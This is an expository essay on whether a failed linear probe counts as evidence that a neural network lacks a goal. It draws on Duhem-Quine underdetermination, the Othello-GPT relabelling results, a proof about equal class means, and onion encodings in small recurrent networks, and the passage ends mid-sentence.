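# The linear representation hypothesis as an assumption in attributing goals to neural networks

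## How a failed probe is supposed to count against a goal

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the properties that a network represents, such as whether a film review is favourable, correspond to fixed directions in the space of those lists. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current popularity of the phrase to Elhage and colleagues (2022), and counts 2 new papers that used it in that year and 447 in 2025. In a substantial share of this work, researchers assume the hypothesis to justify using linear methods and do not test it.

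The assumption matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network pursues some outcome, so they look in its activations for a direction that encodes the outcome and find none. To conclude that the network lacks this goal, they need a premise about how it would have stored the goal, along with several other premises.

### Activations, probes and interventions

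An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and input position. A language model computes one at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. A *direction* is a fixed vector v with the same number of entries, d, as the activation h. A *feature* is any property or quantity that a researcher looks for in the activations. A feature has a direction v if its strength can be read as the projection of h onto v, which is the sum v₁h₁ + … + v_d·h_d when v has length one.

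The usual instrument is the *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared to a thermometer. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many inputs, records the activations and attaches a label to each: this review is favourable, that one is not. The probe is a small classifier that tries to predict the label from the activation:

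softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row per class, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b but not the network. With two classes, the prediction depends on a single direction, the difference between the two rows of W. To predict a quantity instead of a class, the researcher drops the softmax and fits Wh + b directly.

A *null result* is a failure to find what one searched for. A probe gives a null result when it does no better than a baseline, such as guessing the most common label or running a probe on a network with random weights. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the random features of the untrained layers reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe could therefore be right almost every time and still give a null result against a random-weights baseline.

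A probe only reads activations, so to find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers change an activation during a run and watch the output. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, so that later layers receive h + αv instead. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known case, a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

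An *interchange intervention* needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base input but sets part of an activation to the value it would have had on the source input. This is the definition in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). The more common name is activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the terms as synonyms. If the swapped part carries the variable the researcher has in mind, the output should change to what that variable's source value would produce.

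The part to swap can be the whole vector, in which case the method assumes nothing about linearity. It can also be a subspace, and then a linear assumption comes back in. A common version replaces the base activation with

Rᵀ[(I − Π)R·h_base + Π·R·h_source]

where R is a rotation learned from data and Π keeps a number of coordinates fixed in advance. In words: rotate both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source, rotate back.

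### The inference, premise by premise

A *goal attribution* here is the claim that a network has an internal state that represents an outcome and selects actions that bring it about. This is a stronger claim than that the network reliably reaches the outcome. For example, an agent might reach a red door in every maze it is tested on by following the left-hand wall, without any internal state that represents the door.

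Now suppose that a researcher trains a linear probe for this goal, and the probe fails. For the failure to bear on the goal, the researcher must have had a reason to expect success, and that reason runs roughly as follows:

1. The network has goal g.
2. The network encodes g as an internal state.
3. It does so at the layer and input position under study.
4. It does so linearly.
5. The labels match the variable that the network itself computes.
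6. The researcher trained the probe well enough.
7. So the probe should succeed.

Under the definition above, the first premise already includes the second. The second is listed separately because people often attribute goals from behaviour alone, and they may accept the first premise but deny the second, since an agent's goal might not be encoded anywhere. The remaining premises are *auxiliary assumptions*, which are claims other than the hypothesis under test that are needed to derive a prediction from it.

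Researchers have often concluded from a probe's failure that the information is absent. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, quotes Hupkes and colleagues' claim that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the property is not encoded, or at least not in a way that is useful given how the representation is likely to be used. Their qualification provides an argument for the fourth premise. If later layers can use only what they can read linearly, then they cannot use a state that no linear probe can find, and a state they cannot use is not a goal.

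The argument from a failed probe is stronger at the end of a network than in the middle. The last step of a classifier is itself linear, and Alain and Bengio point out that training directly optimizes the last layer to make its classes linearly separable. Any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. A middle layer is followed by further nonlinear layers, which can in principle decode information that no linear readout can. Lee and colleagues describe a real case, in which Hernandez and colleagues (2024) tried to map a language model's activation for a subject to its activation for a related object with a formula of the form Wh + b. The map worked for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives. The model had learned both relations well, so the map's failure did not show that the model lacked the knowledge.

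The third premise can easily be false too. Lee and colleagues collect studies in which probes and steering work best around the middle of a network and worse towards the end. In one 28-layer model, the best layer was the fifteenth. A search of only the last layer might therefore miss a feature that a probe could easily detect in an earlier one.

For the fifth premise, the researcher has to guess which variable the network tracks. An agent heading for the red door might compute the number of steps left along the corridor, while the labels record straight-line distance. Goals pose a further difficulty of their own, because a probe needs labels that vary. If the agent wants the red door in every run, the probe has no contrast to learn, and the researcher has to look for something that changes, such as the door's location.

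The sixth premise is stronger than the others in at least one respect. Training a linear classifier with the standard loss is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the probe cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. It can still do badly if it is trained on too few examples or given too little of the activation. In Alain and Bengio's measurements on ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the network's input had a validation error of 99%, and a probe on the last block had 31%. Each layer computes from the one before, so the input contained all the information about the image that the last block did, and the probe's failure there was not a sign that the information was missing. The probe presumably failed in part because the classes are not linearly separable in raw pixels. But to keep the probes small, the researchers had also averaged each channel over the whole image, which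 leaves very little information at the input. The 99% figure alone does not show how much each factor contributed.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, described this problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He argued that a physicist always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, because the prediction follows from all of them. When the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed."

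Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic with two schemas. Some hypotheses imply an observation directly: if h, then O; not O; therefore not h. Kepler's first law is like this, because a planet whose observed positions do not lie on an ellipse refutes it. Newton's first law is not. It yields predictions about planets only along with the other laws of motion, the law of gravity and a set of auxiliary assumptions A, so a failure refutes the conjunction and leaves its members standing. The probe argument has the second form. Numbering the premises as above:

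If P1 through P6 are all true, the probe will succeed. The probe does not succeed, so at least one of P1 through P6 is false.

Nothing in the logic singles out P1.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, took the idea much further. He argued that our statements about the external world face experience only "as a corporate body", and that what is tested is the whole of science. He also held that we can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, and that no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. Duhem had confined his thesis to physics, expressly excluding physiology, and had in mind groups of assumptions of limited size.

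The modest version of the argument is enough for probes, and it is also more plausible. Gillies observes that the astronomers who predicted the orbit of Uranus did not rely on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. Likewise, a failed probe casts doubt on half a dozen premises, but not on arithmetic. Gillies also rejects Duhem's boundary between disciplines, because physics contains some laws that can be falsified directly and other sciences contain hypotheses that can be tested only in groups. The argument can therefore cover neural networks.

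If logic does not determine which premise to give up, scientists need another way to choose. Duhem thought they relied on what he called good sense. After Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the theory that light consists of particles. He could have kept the theory by altering an auxiliary assumption, but Duhem thought it would have been unreasonable to hold out longer. Quine proposed favoring simplicity and disturbing the existing system of beliefs as little as possible.

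Neither recipe is very precise, and good sense can mislead badly, as the standard pair of examples shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discusses both. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They worked out where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so Leverrier again postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found it, and the fault turned out to lie in Newton's theory, which general relativity replaced.

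Explaining a null result by saying that the goal is represented nonlinearly is like explaining irregularities in a planet's orbit by proposing an unseen planet. The added assumption may be right, as it was for Neptune, or wrong, as it was for Vulcan. The Neptune hypothesis was respectable because it predicted a planet of a certain mass at a certain place, which astronomers could look for. A researcher who says that a network represents a goal nonlinearly should likewise be able to specify the form and location of that representation, and then test for it. Without those details, no failed search could count as evidence against the goal.

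### Undercutting the step to absence

Null results still have some value, though they fall short of proof. The inference from "the probe found nothing" to "the goal is absent" is best understood as *defeasible*, like most good reasoning. One accepts the conclusion by default and withdraws it when specific evidence against it appears, so it matters what sort of evidence would defeat the inference.

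In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher Pollock uses a story about swans to distinguish two sorts of defeater. Someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that not all swans are white. His testimony is a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting defeater*, a reason not to rely on Herbert's testimony. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert might be right by accident. But once Herbert's testimony is discounted, the original argument from the white swans is as strong as it was before.

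An agent's behaviour gives some reason to attribute a goal to it, and a failed linear probe gives a reason to deny that goal. The discovery that networks encode some features nonlinearly weakens the step from "not found" to "absent". For example, Csordás and colleagues found recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric shells. Such a finding provides no evidence that the goal is present. It returns the case for the goal to what the behaviour supported before anyone ran the probe, which may have been very little.

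Rebutting the claim that the goal is absent would require a different kind of evidence. For example, an interchange intervention could copy an internal state from a run in which the agent heads for the blue door into a run in which it heads for the red door. If the agent then went to the blue door, that would be initial evidence against the claim.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference in size. Suppose a network has a 50% chance of having the goal, and a network without the goal always gives a null result. Suppose also that, if the goal is there, each of the four premises P3 to P6 holds independently with probability 0.9, and the probe succeeds exactly when all four hold. Then the probe succeeds on a network with the goal about 66% of the time, and a null result lowers the probability of the goal from 50% to about 26%. If a counterexample reduces confidence in linearity from 0.9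 to 0.5, the same null result lowers the probability only to about 39%. If the researcher were certain that the encoding was not linear, the null result would leave the probability at 50%, and no amount of doubt about linearity would raise it above that.

The closer a counterexample is to the case being studied, the more it should lower confidence in linearity. A nonlinear code for position in a small recurrent network is a weak reason to doubt that a large language model represents goals linearly, but finding one for a quantity similar to a goal, in the same layer of the same language model, would be a strong reason.

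### Which linear hypothesis the inference needs

The fourth premise is often defended by appeal to "the" linear representation hypothesis, but there are several. Lee and colleagues take from Smith (2024) a distinction between two forms:

- The *strong* form holds that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions.
- The *weak* form holds that they represent some features in this way.

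The strong form would establish the fourth premise for any goal, but a single sound counterexample would make it false, and Lee and colleagues list several candidates. A good deal of evidence supports the weak form, but it doesn't establish the premise for any particular goal, because that goal may not be among the features that are linearly represented. Lee and colleagues complain that this looseness also makes the weak form nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a troublesome feature was not one of those intended.

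A failed probe can count against a goal only if there is a specific claim for it to test, about one feature in one network. Lee and colleagues propose to state all such claims relative to a model, a location in it, a feature and a distribution of inputs. Once those are fixed, the feature counts as linearly represented if some W and b exist such that Wh + b, where h is the activation at that location, predicts the label with an expected error below a set tolerance. If the best possible probe fails on plenty of data, the claim is false. A null result can therefore refute the linear encoding of a labelled feature almost directly, but it counts against the goal only in combination with the other premises.

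A "linear" feature can mean one with a single direction or one that occupies a linear subspace of several dimensions. Suppose an agent encodes its heading, an angle θ, as a point on a circle with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. No single projection recovers the heading, because each value fits two angles, one the mirror image of the other. A researcher who searched for one direction whose projection rises steadily with the angle would get a null result. But a probe with two rows in W can recover both coordinates perfectly, and together they determine the angle. Language models seem to represent the days of the week on a similar circle. Such features are counterexamples to the claim that every feature has its own single direction, but they are much weaker evidence against linear probing, because a probe with enough outputs and suitable labels can still find them.

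The methods also do not all test the same thing. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* lists three notions of linear representation: parallel differences between word pairs (king minus queen, man minus woman), success of a probe, and success of a steering vector. The speaker says the three have no obvious connection, but he and his colleagues proved that they coincide under a suitable inner product (the rule that fixes angles between vectors). Lee and colleagues caution that the proof covers only the final layer. In other layers, a researcher cannot assume that a feature a probe can detect will respond to steering, or that a probe would have failed if steering did.

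The claim that one can read a feature from an activation (*formation*) is different from the claim that the network's later computation depends on that representation (*use*). A probe's result is evidence only about formation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a simple network built so that a probe finds information that plays no causal role. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

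Interventions give evidence about whether a network uses a variable, but they also have limits. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on methods for locating variables inside networks, warns that a high success rate in interchange interventions supports a proposed match between variable and activation on the pairs of inputs tested, but does not by itself establish that the match is exact.

To attribute a goal to a network is to claim that the network uses an internal state to select actions. A linear probe may succeed in reading a state that the network ignores, or fail to read a nonlinear state that the network uses. The definition that Lee and colleagues propose excludes the second case, because it defines use only for representations that have already passed the linear test. An agent whose every move depended on a nonlinearly encoded goal would fail their test for formation and never reach the test for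 use. Swapping the whole activation between two runs could still reveal such a goal, but it would also swap everything else that the activation encodes.

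## An Othello network and the choice of labels

In 2022, researchers got a null result of this kind from a small network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes failed to distinguish black discs from white ones in its activations, and the researchers concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Within a year, other researchers had changed the labels, and linear probes on the same network identified the state of the board almost perfectly.

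In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore recolour discs far across the board, which makes it hard to work out the position from a list of moves.

### Black and white

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models, to continue such lists. It has eight layers, and its activations have 512 entries. Each input token names the square of one move, and the network predicts the next move. It receives neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so it had no strategy to imitate. Its top prediction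 was illegal in 93.29% of cases before training and 0.01% after. Memorization does not explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, still made an illegal prediction only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes did poorly at every layer, with a lowest error of 20.4%, against 26.7% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7% after the seventh layer. The same kind of probe never got below 25.4% on an untrained network, so the probe could not simply have worked out the board from traces of the moves. Repeating the training with 100 random seeds gave error rates with standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so bad luck in training does not explain the linear probes' poor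 results.

The linear probes, with an error of 20%, failed almost completely at identifying the colour of discs. About 53% of the squares are empty, and empty squares are easy to identify because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would have an error of about 23.5%, only slightly worse than the linear probes.

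Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to test whether it used the information that the nonlinear probe decoded. They chose a square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent, moving the probe's output for that square towards a disc of the other colour. The edits worked best when made at the fourth layer and every later one. The researchers then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Editing reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation as well as forming it. The researchers concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way."

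### Mine and yours

In March 2023, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* described about 20 hours of work on the same network. Nanda thought the earlier results could mean either that the network represented the board nonlinearly or that it represented some simpler features linearly, which the nonlinear probe then combined into colours. He expected the second, though he counted the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first. He reports that Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had thought the representation was nonlinear.

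The clue came from a single neuron that seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when square D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases the pattern was an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2. In hindsight, this encoding makes sense because the network has to predict moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

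Nanda trained one linear probe on the odd moves and another on the even moves. Both were close to perfect, and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other, so a single probe for black and white trained on all the moves would have had to point in two opposite directions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea more systematically by relabelling every square as mine, yours or empty and training linear probes again. Their accuracy reached 99% at layer 4 and peaked at 99.6%. With black, white and empty as the labels, linear probes never got above 75%, and nonlinear probes peaked at 98.7%, slightly below the linear probes with the new labels.

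They also replaced the gradient descent with simple steering along the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at each layer. The average number of errors per position came out as follows:

| Edit to the activations | Changing a disc's colour | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent on a nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

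The success of the gradient edits was therefore little evidence about whether the encoding was linear, because a nonlinear method of intervention can also work on a linear representation. Gradient descent changes an activation in whatever way alters the probe's output, which can include moving it along a straight line.

The network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one input position to another, provide evidence for "mine" and "yours" that does not depend on the board probes. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others attend only to the opponent's. The rules of the game, the single neuron, the attention heads and the steering results therefore all support the same choice of labels. This agreement matters because a researcher with enough freedom to choose labels could probably make many encodings look linear.

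The board representation does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often predicts the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the first where probes decode the whole board correctly. The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since most of the few empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the board representation still worked in this phase, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. A network can apparently use a representation and also have other ways of reaching the same output, which complicates any claim that its behaviour depends on that representation.

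Later studies support the main finding, though not all of them test linearity. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compares the old labels with the new, relative ones and also finds that the relative labels suit linear probes, even in a single-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and found that the features were very similar across models. These results are more direct evidence that networks learn the board from lists of moves than that they encode it linearly.

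### Why the colour probes failed

For an occupied square, let a be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let b be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is the product ab, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Logicians call this relation *exclusive-or*. The colour depends on whether a and b agree, and neither alone gives any information about it.

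Now suppose that the network encodes both variables linearly, so that its activation is

h = a·u + b·v

where u and v are two directions, neither a multiple of the other. If the four combinations are equally common, the data consist of four points:

| Whose disc | Who moves | Activation h | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine (a = +1) | black (b = +1) | u + v | black |
| yours (a = −1) | white (b = −1) | −u − v | black |
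| mine (a = +1) | white (b = −1) | u − v | white |
| yours (a = −1) | black (b = +1) | −u + v | white |

No linear probe can classify all four points correctly, because the two black points average to zero and so do the two white points. Let the probe's score be w·h + c, and let it answer "black" when the score is positive. The scores in each pair then add up to 2c. To classify every point correctly, the probe would need 2c to be positive for the black pair and zero or negative for the white pair, which is impossible because c is the same for both.

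Belrose and colleagues prove a general version of this in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a network's activations. Their theorem covers any set of classes that each have a probability above zero, and predictors of the form Wh + b, where b is now a vector of offsets. All the classes have the same mean activation if and only if, for every nonnegative loss that is convex in the prediction, no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. These losses include the standard log loss for training classifiers.

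The proof in one direction uses a basic property of convex functions: averaging several predictions first and then computing the loss never gives a higher loss than computing the losses and averaging those. So the expected loss of a linear predictor is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by the mean of its class. When the class means are equal, this replacement gives every input the same prediction, and a constant could do as well. For the other direction, start from the best constant predictor under log loss and ask whether changing the weights would help. For a class with probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to its row of weights is

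p·(mean of h over all inputs − mean of h within the class)

If the means differ, the slope is not zero for some class, so a small step downhill beats the constant.

The theorem implies that when the class means are equal, more data or a better optimizer will not make a linear probe trained on such a loss succeed. Researchers can easily check for this by comparing the class means before they train anything. But an activation can determine the label completely even when the means are equal, as the four points above do.

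The theorem concerns expected loss for convex losses, so it does not rule out accuracy above chance. In the example, if w is chosen so that w·u = w·v = 1, the four points have w·h equal to 2, −2, 0 and 0. A hand-set rule that answers "black" whenever w·h exceeds 1 is 75% accurate, because it misses only the black point at −2. No linear probe can improve on a constant 50% prediction under log loss, however, so training with that loss would give zero weights and a probability of 50% for each colour. In the real network, the class means need not coincide exactly, since some squares are more often black than white at a given stage of the game. A linear probe can therefore pick up a little information about colour.

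A nonlinear probe needs very little extra machinery to solve the example. Let ReLU be the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With the same w,

ab = ReLU(w·h) + ReLU(−w·h) − 1

for all four points. Two hidden units are enough. Nanda speculates that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues did something like this, reading whose turn it was and whose disc it was and combining the two. If so, the probe computed the colour itself, and its accuracy did not show that the network had a separate representation of colour. (This is one of several problems with more powerful probes.)

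The next layer of a network could also compute the colour with two such units. But the Othello network does not seem to need black and white, and the information it does use is linearly readable. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the lack of a linear code for black and white that the network had no linear code for the discs.

The two papers therefore do not contradict each other, as Nanda and colleagues say themselves. Li and colleagues were right that no linear probe reads absolute colour well. The case undermines the premise that the labels match the variable the network computes. The later paper includes an example from Wattenberg of how hard it can be to identify that variable. Suppose a network that calculates gravitational force has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. One can call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation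 of squared distance, and the second description may be more natural because Newton's law uses the square. Whether a representation is linear thus depends on the choice of feature, which is one reason Lee and colleagues want each claim of linearity to specify its feature.

### Linear storage without linear readability

In the Othello example, a change of labels is enough to make linear probes work. This remedy is not always available, because a feature can have its own direction in activation space and still be impossible to read linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

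h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m·a_m

*Linear accessibility* means that for each feature i there is a probe vector bᵢ whose product with h recovers the strength zᵢ, up to a small error.

A network can store a feature that no linear formula can recover. Suppose a single neuron stores two features that are never both on. The first adds 1 to the neuron's value when it is on, and the second adds 2. The value is then 0, 1 or 2, and you can tell from it which feature, if either, is on. But the first feature is on only at the middle value, so no linear formula or single threshold can recover it.

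Garg and colleagues ask how large an activation must be to avoid this problem. Let d be the number of entries in the activation, m the number of features, k the largest number of features that are active (not zero) on any one input, and ε the largest error allowed in any reading. Feature strengths lie between −1 and 1. Their bounds, leaving out constant factors, are:

- If any method of decoding is allowed, d of order k·log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from the theory of compressed sensing, and the recovery is exact.
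- If the decoding must be linear, d of order k²·log m is enough.
- With linear decoding, d must also be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). This holds when ε is larger than √5·k^(3/2)/√m, a mild condition if there are many more features than are ever active together.

The constants in the second and third bounds depend on ε. The square comes from interference, meaning that a probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If k of these each contribute ε/k, the total error can reach ε. The overlaps must therefore shrink as k grows, and fitting in many directions with such small overlaps takes more dimensions. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of active features doubles the size needed for general decoding and roughly quadruples it for linear decoding.

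For activations between these sizes, features can be stored along directions and recovered exactly by a nonlinear method, but no set of linear probes can read all of them accurately on all inputs. Garg and colleagues show that giving the probes an offset and an activation function barely changes this. The result is mathematical and does not show that any actual language model is in this range. It also concerns all the features together, so a probe for one feature might work well even when others fail. The upper bound is encouraging for linear methods, because the number of features that linear probes can read may grow exponentially with d if few features are active at a time.

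A second consequence, which matters for interventions, is that the direction aᵢ along which the network stores a feature can differ from the vector bᵢ that reads it. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are almost perpendicular for every feature, though such cases disappear when all the vectors have length close to one. To read its own feature correctly, a probe has to avoid the storage directions of the other features, and this can pull it far away from that feature's direction. Adding bᵢ to the activation may then barely strengthen the feature, even though bᵢ reads it accurately. A steering experiment that fails with a probe's vector might still succeed with the storage direction, so the failure is weak evidence that the network ignores the feature.

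### Goals defined relative to the agent

In the Othello studies, the main network learned to predict random legal moves, and the probes recovered the state of the board rather than a goal. The studies matter for goal attribution because an agent may well encode what it is pursuing relative to itself, while researchers label their data from an outside observer's point of view.

Suppose an agent is in an east-west corridor, with the door it is looking for at one end. It encodes whether the door is ahead or behind (a) and whether it is facing east or west (b). The door is to the east exactly when a and b agree. If all four combinations are equally common, a researcher who labels the data "east" and "west" gets the same four points as before. The two class means coincide and the linear probe fails, though it would succeed with the labels "ahead" and "behind".

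Relative encoding does not always cause this failure. Suppose the agent always faces east and encodes its own position along the corridor and its distance to the door. The door's absolute position is the sum of these two numbers. If both are linear in the activation, so is their sum, and a probe trained on absolute position would work. The failure arises when converting the relative variable to the absolute one requires multiplication, as when the agent's heading reverses the sign. A system that plays both sides of a game could have the same problem. If it represents "I am winning", a probe for "white is winning" trained on positions from both players' turns could fail badly.

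Researchers can partly guard against this by splitting the data by a variable that might reverse the encoding, such as whose turn it is, and training a separate probe on each part. If both probes succeed and their directions are nearly opposite, as Nanda found for odd and even moves, the encoding probably changes sign with that variable. A large gap in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes is another warning, although it does not show which variable is missing.

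It is hard to know where to split. In Othello the choice was not obvious beforehand, though it looks obvious now because the game has only two players and its rules treat them symmetrically. The clue came from a neuron rather than from a list of candidate labels. Researchers looking for an agent's goal usually have no rulebook from which to infer the right description, and the encoding might depend on the agent's role, its current task or the person it is dealing with. Until they have tried the plausible alternatives, doubt about the labels weakens a null result as much as an equal doubt about linearity does.

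## Onion encodings in small recurrent networks

Linear probes worked on the Othello network once researchers changed the labels. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks trained to repeat a list of symbols. Linear probes fail on these networks even though the obvious labels are the right ones. Each network has to hold the whole list in one vector before it starts repeating, so if it repeats the list correctly, the vector must contain the list. In networks that repeated 97% of lists correctly, a linear probe on that vector recovered about 1%.

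### The task and the update gate

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single activation, the *hidden state*, at every step. In this task, the network receives one to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, with repeats allowed, followed by a marker. It must then output the same tokens in the same order. During output, it receives each token it produces as its next input, which is called *autoregressive* decoding, or feedback for short.

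The researchers trained the networks on a million random sequences and tested them on 5,000 others. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence matched. Networks with 64 entries in the hidden state scored 97%, and those with 128 or more scored 100% after rounding.

The networks were built from *gated recurrent units* (GRUs). At step t, a GRU computes a candidate state u_t from the current token and the previous state, then mixes it with the previous state:

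h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector z_t is the *update gate*, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. An entry near 1 (open) replaces the old value with the new one, while an entry near 0 (closed) keeps the old value. The network computes the gate from the current token and the previous state, so it can learn when to open and close the gate.

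The gate also controls how strongly each token is present in the final state. In a simplified case where all entries share one gate value and the candidate is a fixed vector for the current token, token j enters the state with weight z_j, and every later step t multiplies that weight by 1 − z_t. If the gate value stays constant, the latest tokens have the largest weights, because fewer steps have shrunk them. For the earliest tokens to have the largest weights, the gate value has to fall as the sequence goes on. For example, gate values of 1, 0.286 and 0.103 give three tokens weights of 0.641, 0.256 and 0.103, each 0.4 times the one before.

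### Looking for subspaces

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that the final state has a separate linear subspace for each position in the list. They tested this with interchange interventions. Suppose the target list is K M P R. The base list, say T M W R, keeps some of the target's tokens and has random ones elsewhere. The source list, say K F P G, has the missing tokens. If each position has its own subspace, copying the contents of the subspaces for positions one and three from the source state into the base state should make the network output K M P R.

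The researchers kept the GRU frozen and learned a rotation of its state, along with an assignment of each rotated coordinate to at most one position. The assignment let positions have subspaces of different sizes, since a network might use more dimensions for the first token, which is always present, than for the ninth. The swaps worked in 100% of cases for networks with 1,024 entries in their state, 91% for those with 512, and 0% for those with 64.

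The researchers next guessed that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network with feedback, which could output M, then find the stored pair that begins with M and output the other member. This method would fail on lists that contain M twice, so the network would also need some other mechanism. Each token in the middle of a list belongs to two pairs, so the researchers replaced one token at a time and swapped both pairs. This worked in 97% of cases with 256 entries and 54% with 128, but only 1% with 64.

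### Peeling a three-token onion

The researchers then plotted the gate values over time. In a network with 1,024 entries, the gates for different entries closed sharply at different positions, leaving each token in its own group of entries. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together. This suggested a third hypothesis, that the network uses the same set of token directions at every position and encodes position by magnitude, with the earliest token largest. The researchers called this an *onion representation* because the network has to remove the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

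They also built a toy model that works this way by design. It adds up the token vectors, multiplying each by a scale that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor γ = 0.4 at every step. After the tokens a, b and c, the state is

h = a + 0.4b + 0.16c

The toy model learns its token vectors. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that they have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and that the output layer scores each symbol by projecting the state onto that symbol's vector. The model outputs the symbol with the highest score, then receives it as input and subtracts its vector from the state at the matching scale.

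| State | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c | Output | Subtracted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 0.4b + 0.16c | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | a | a |
| 0.4b + 0.16c | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | b | 0.4b |
| 0.16c | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | c | 0.16c |

The other 27 symbols score zero throughout. The linear output layer always returns the earliest token the model has not yet output.

This works on every list only if each token outweighs everything stored after it, even when the later tokens are all the same. In the list a, b, b, b, the three copies of b add up to 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624, which is less than 1, so the model correctly starts with a. With γ = 0.6 they would add up to 1.176, and the model would start with b. The later tokens can add up to at most γ/(1 − γ) times the current one, which is below 1 whenever γ is below 0.5. The researchers trained five toy models with γ = 0.4, and all five repeated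 every validation sequence correctly.

Suppose someone trains a linear probe to read the *second* token from the state a + 0.4b + 0.16c. Let x_k be the projection of the state onto the vector of symbol k. In a list of three different tokens, x_k is 1 for the first symbol, 0.4 for the second, 0.16 for the third and 0 for any symbol not in the list. To identify the second token, the probe must pick out 0.4 and reject 0, 0.16 and 1, which is impossible with a score that rises or falls steadily with x_k.

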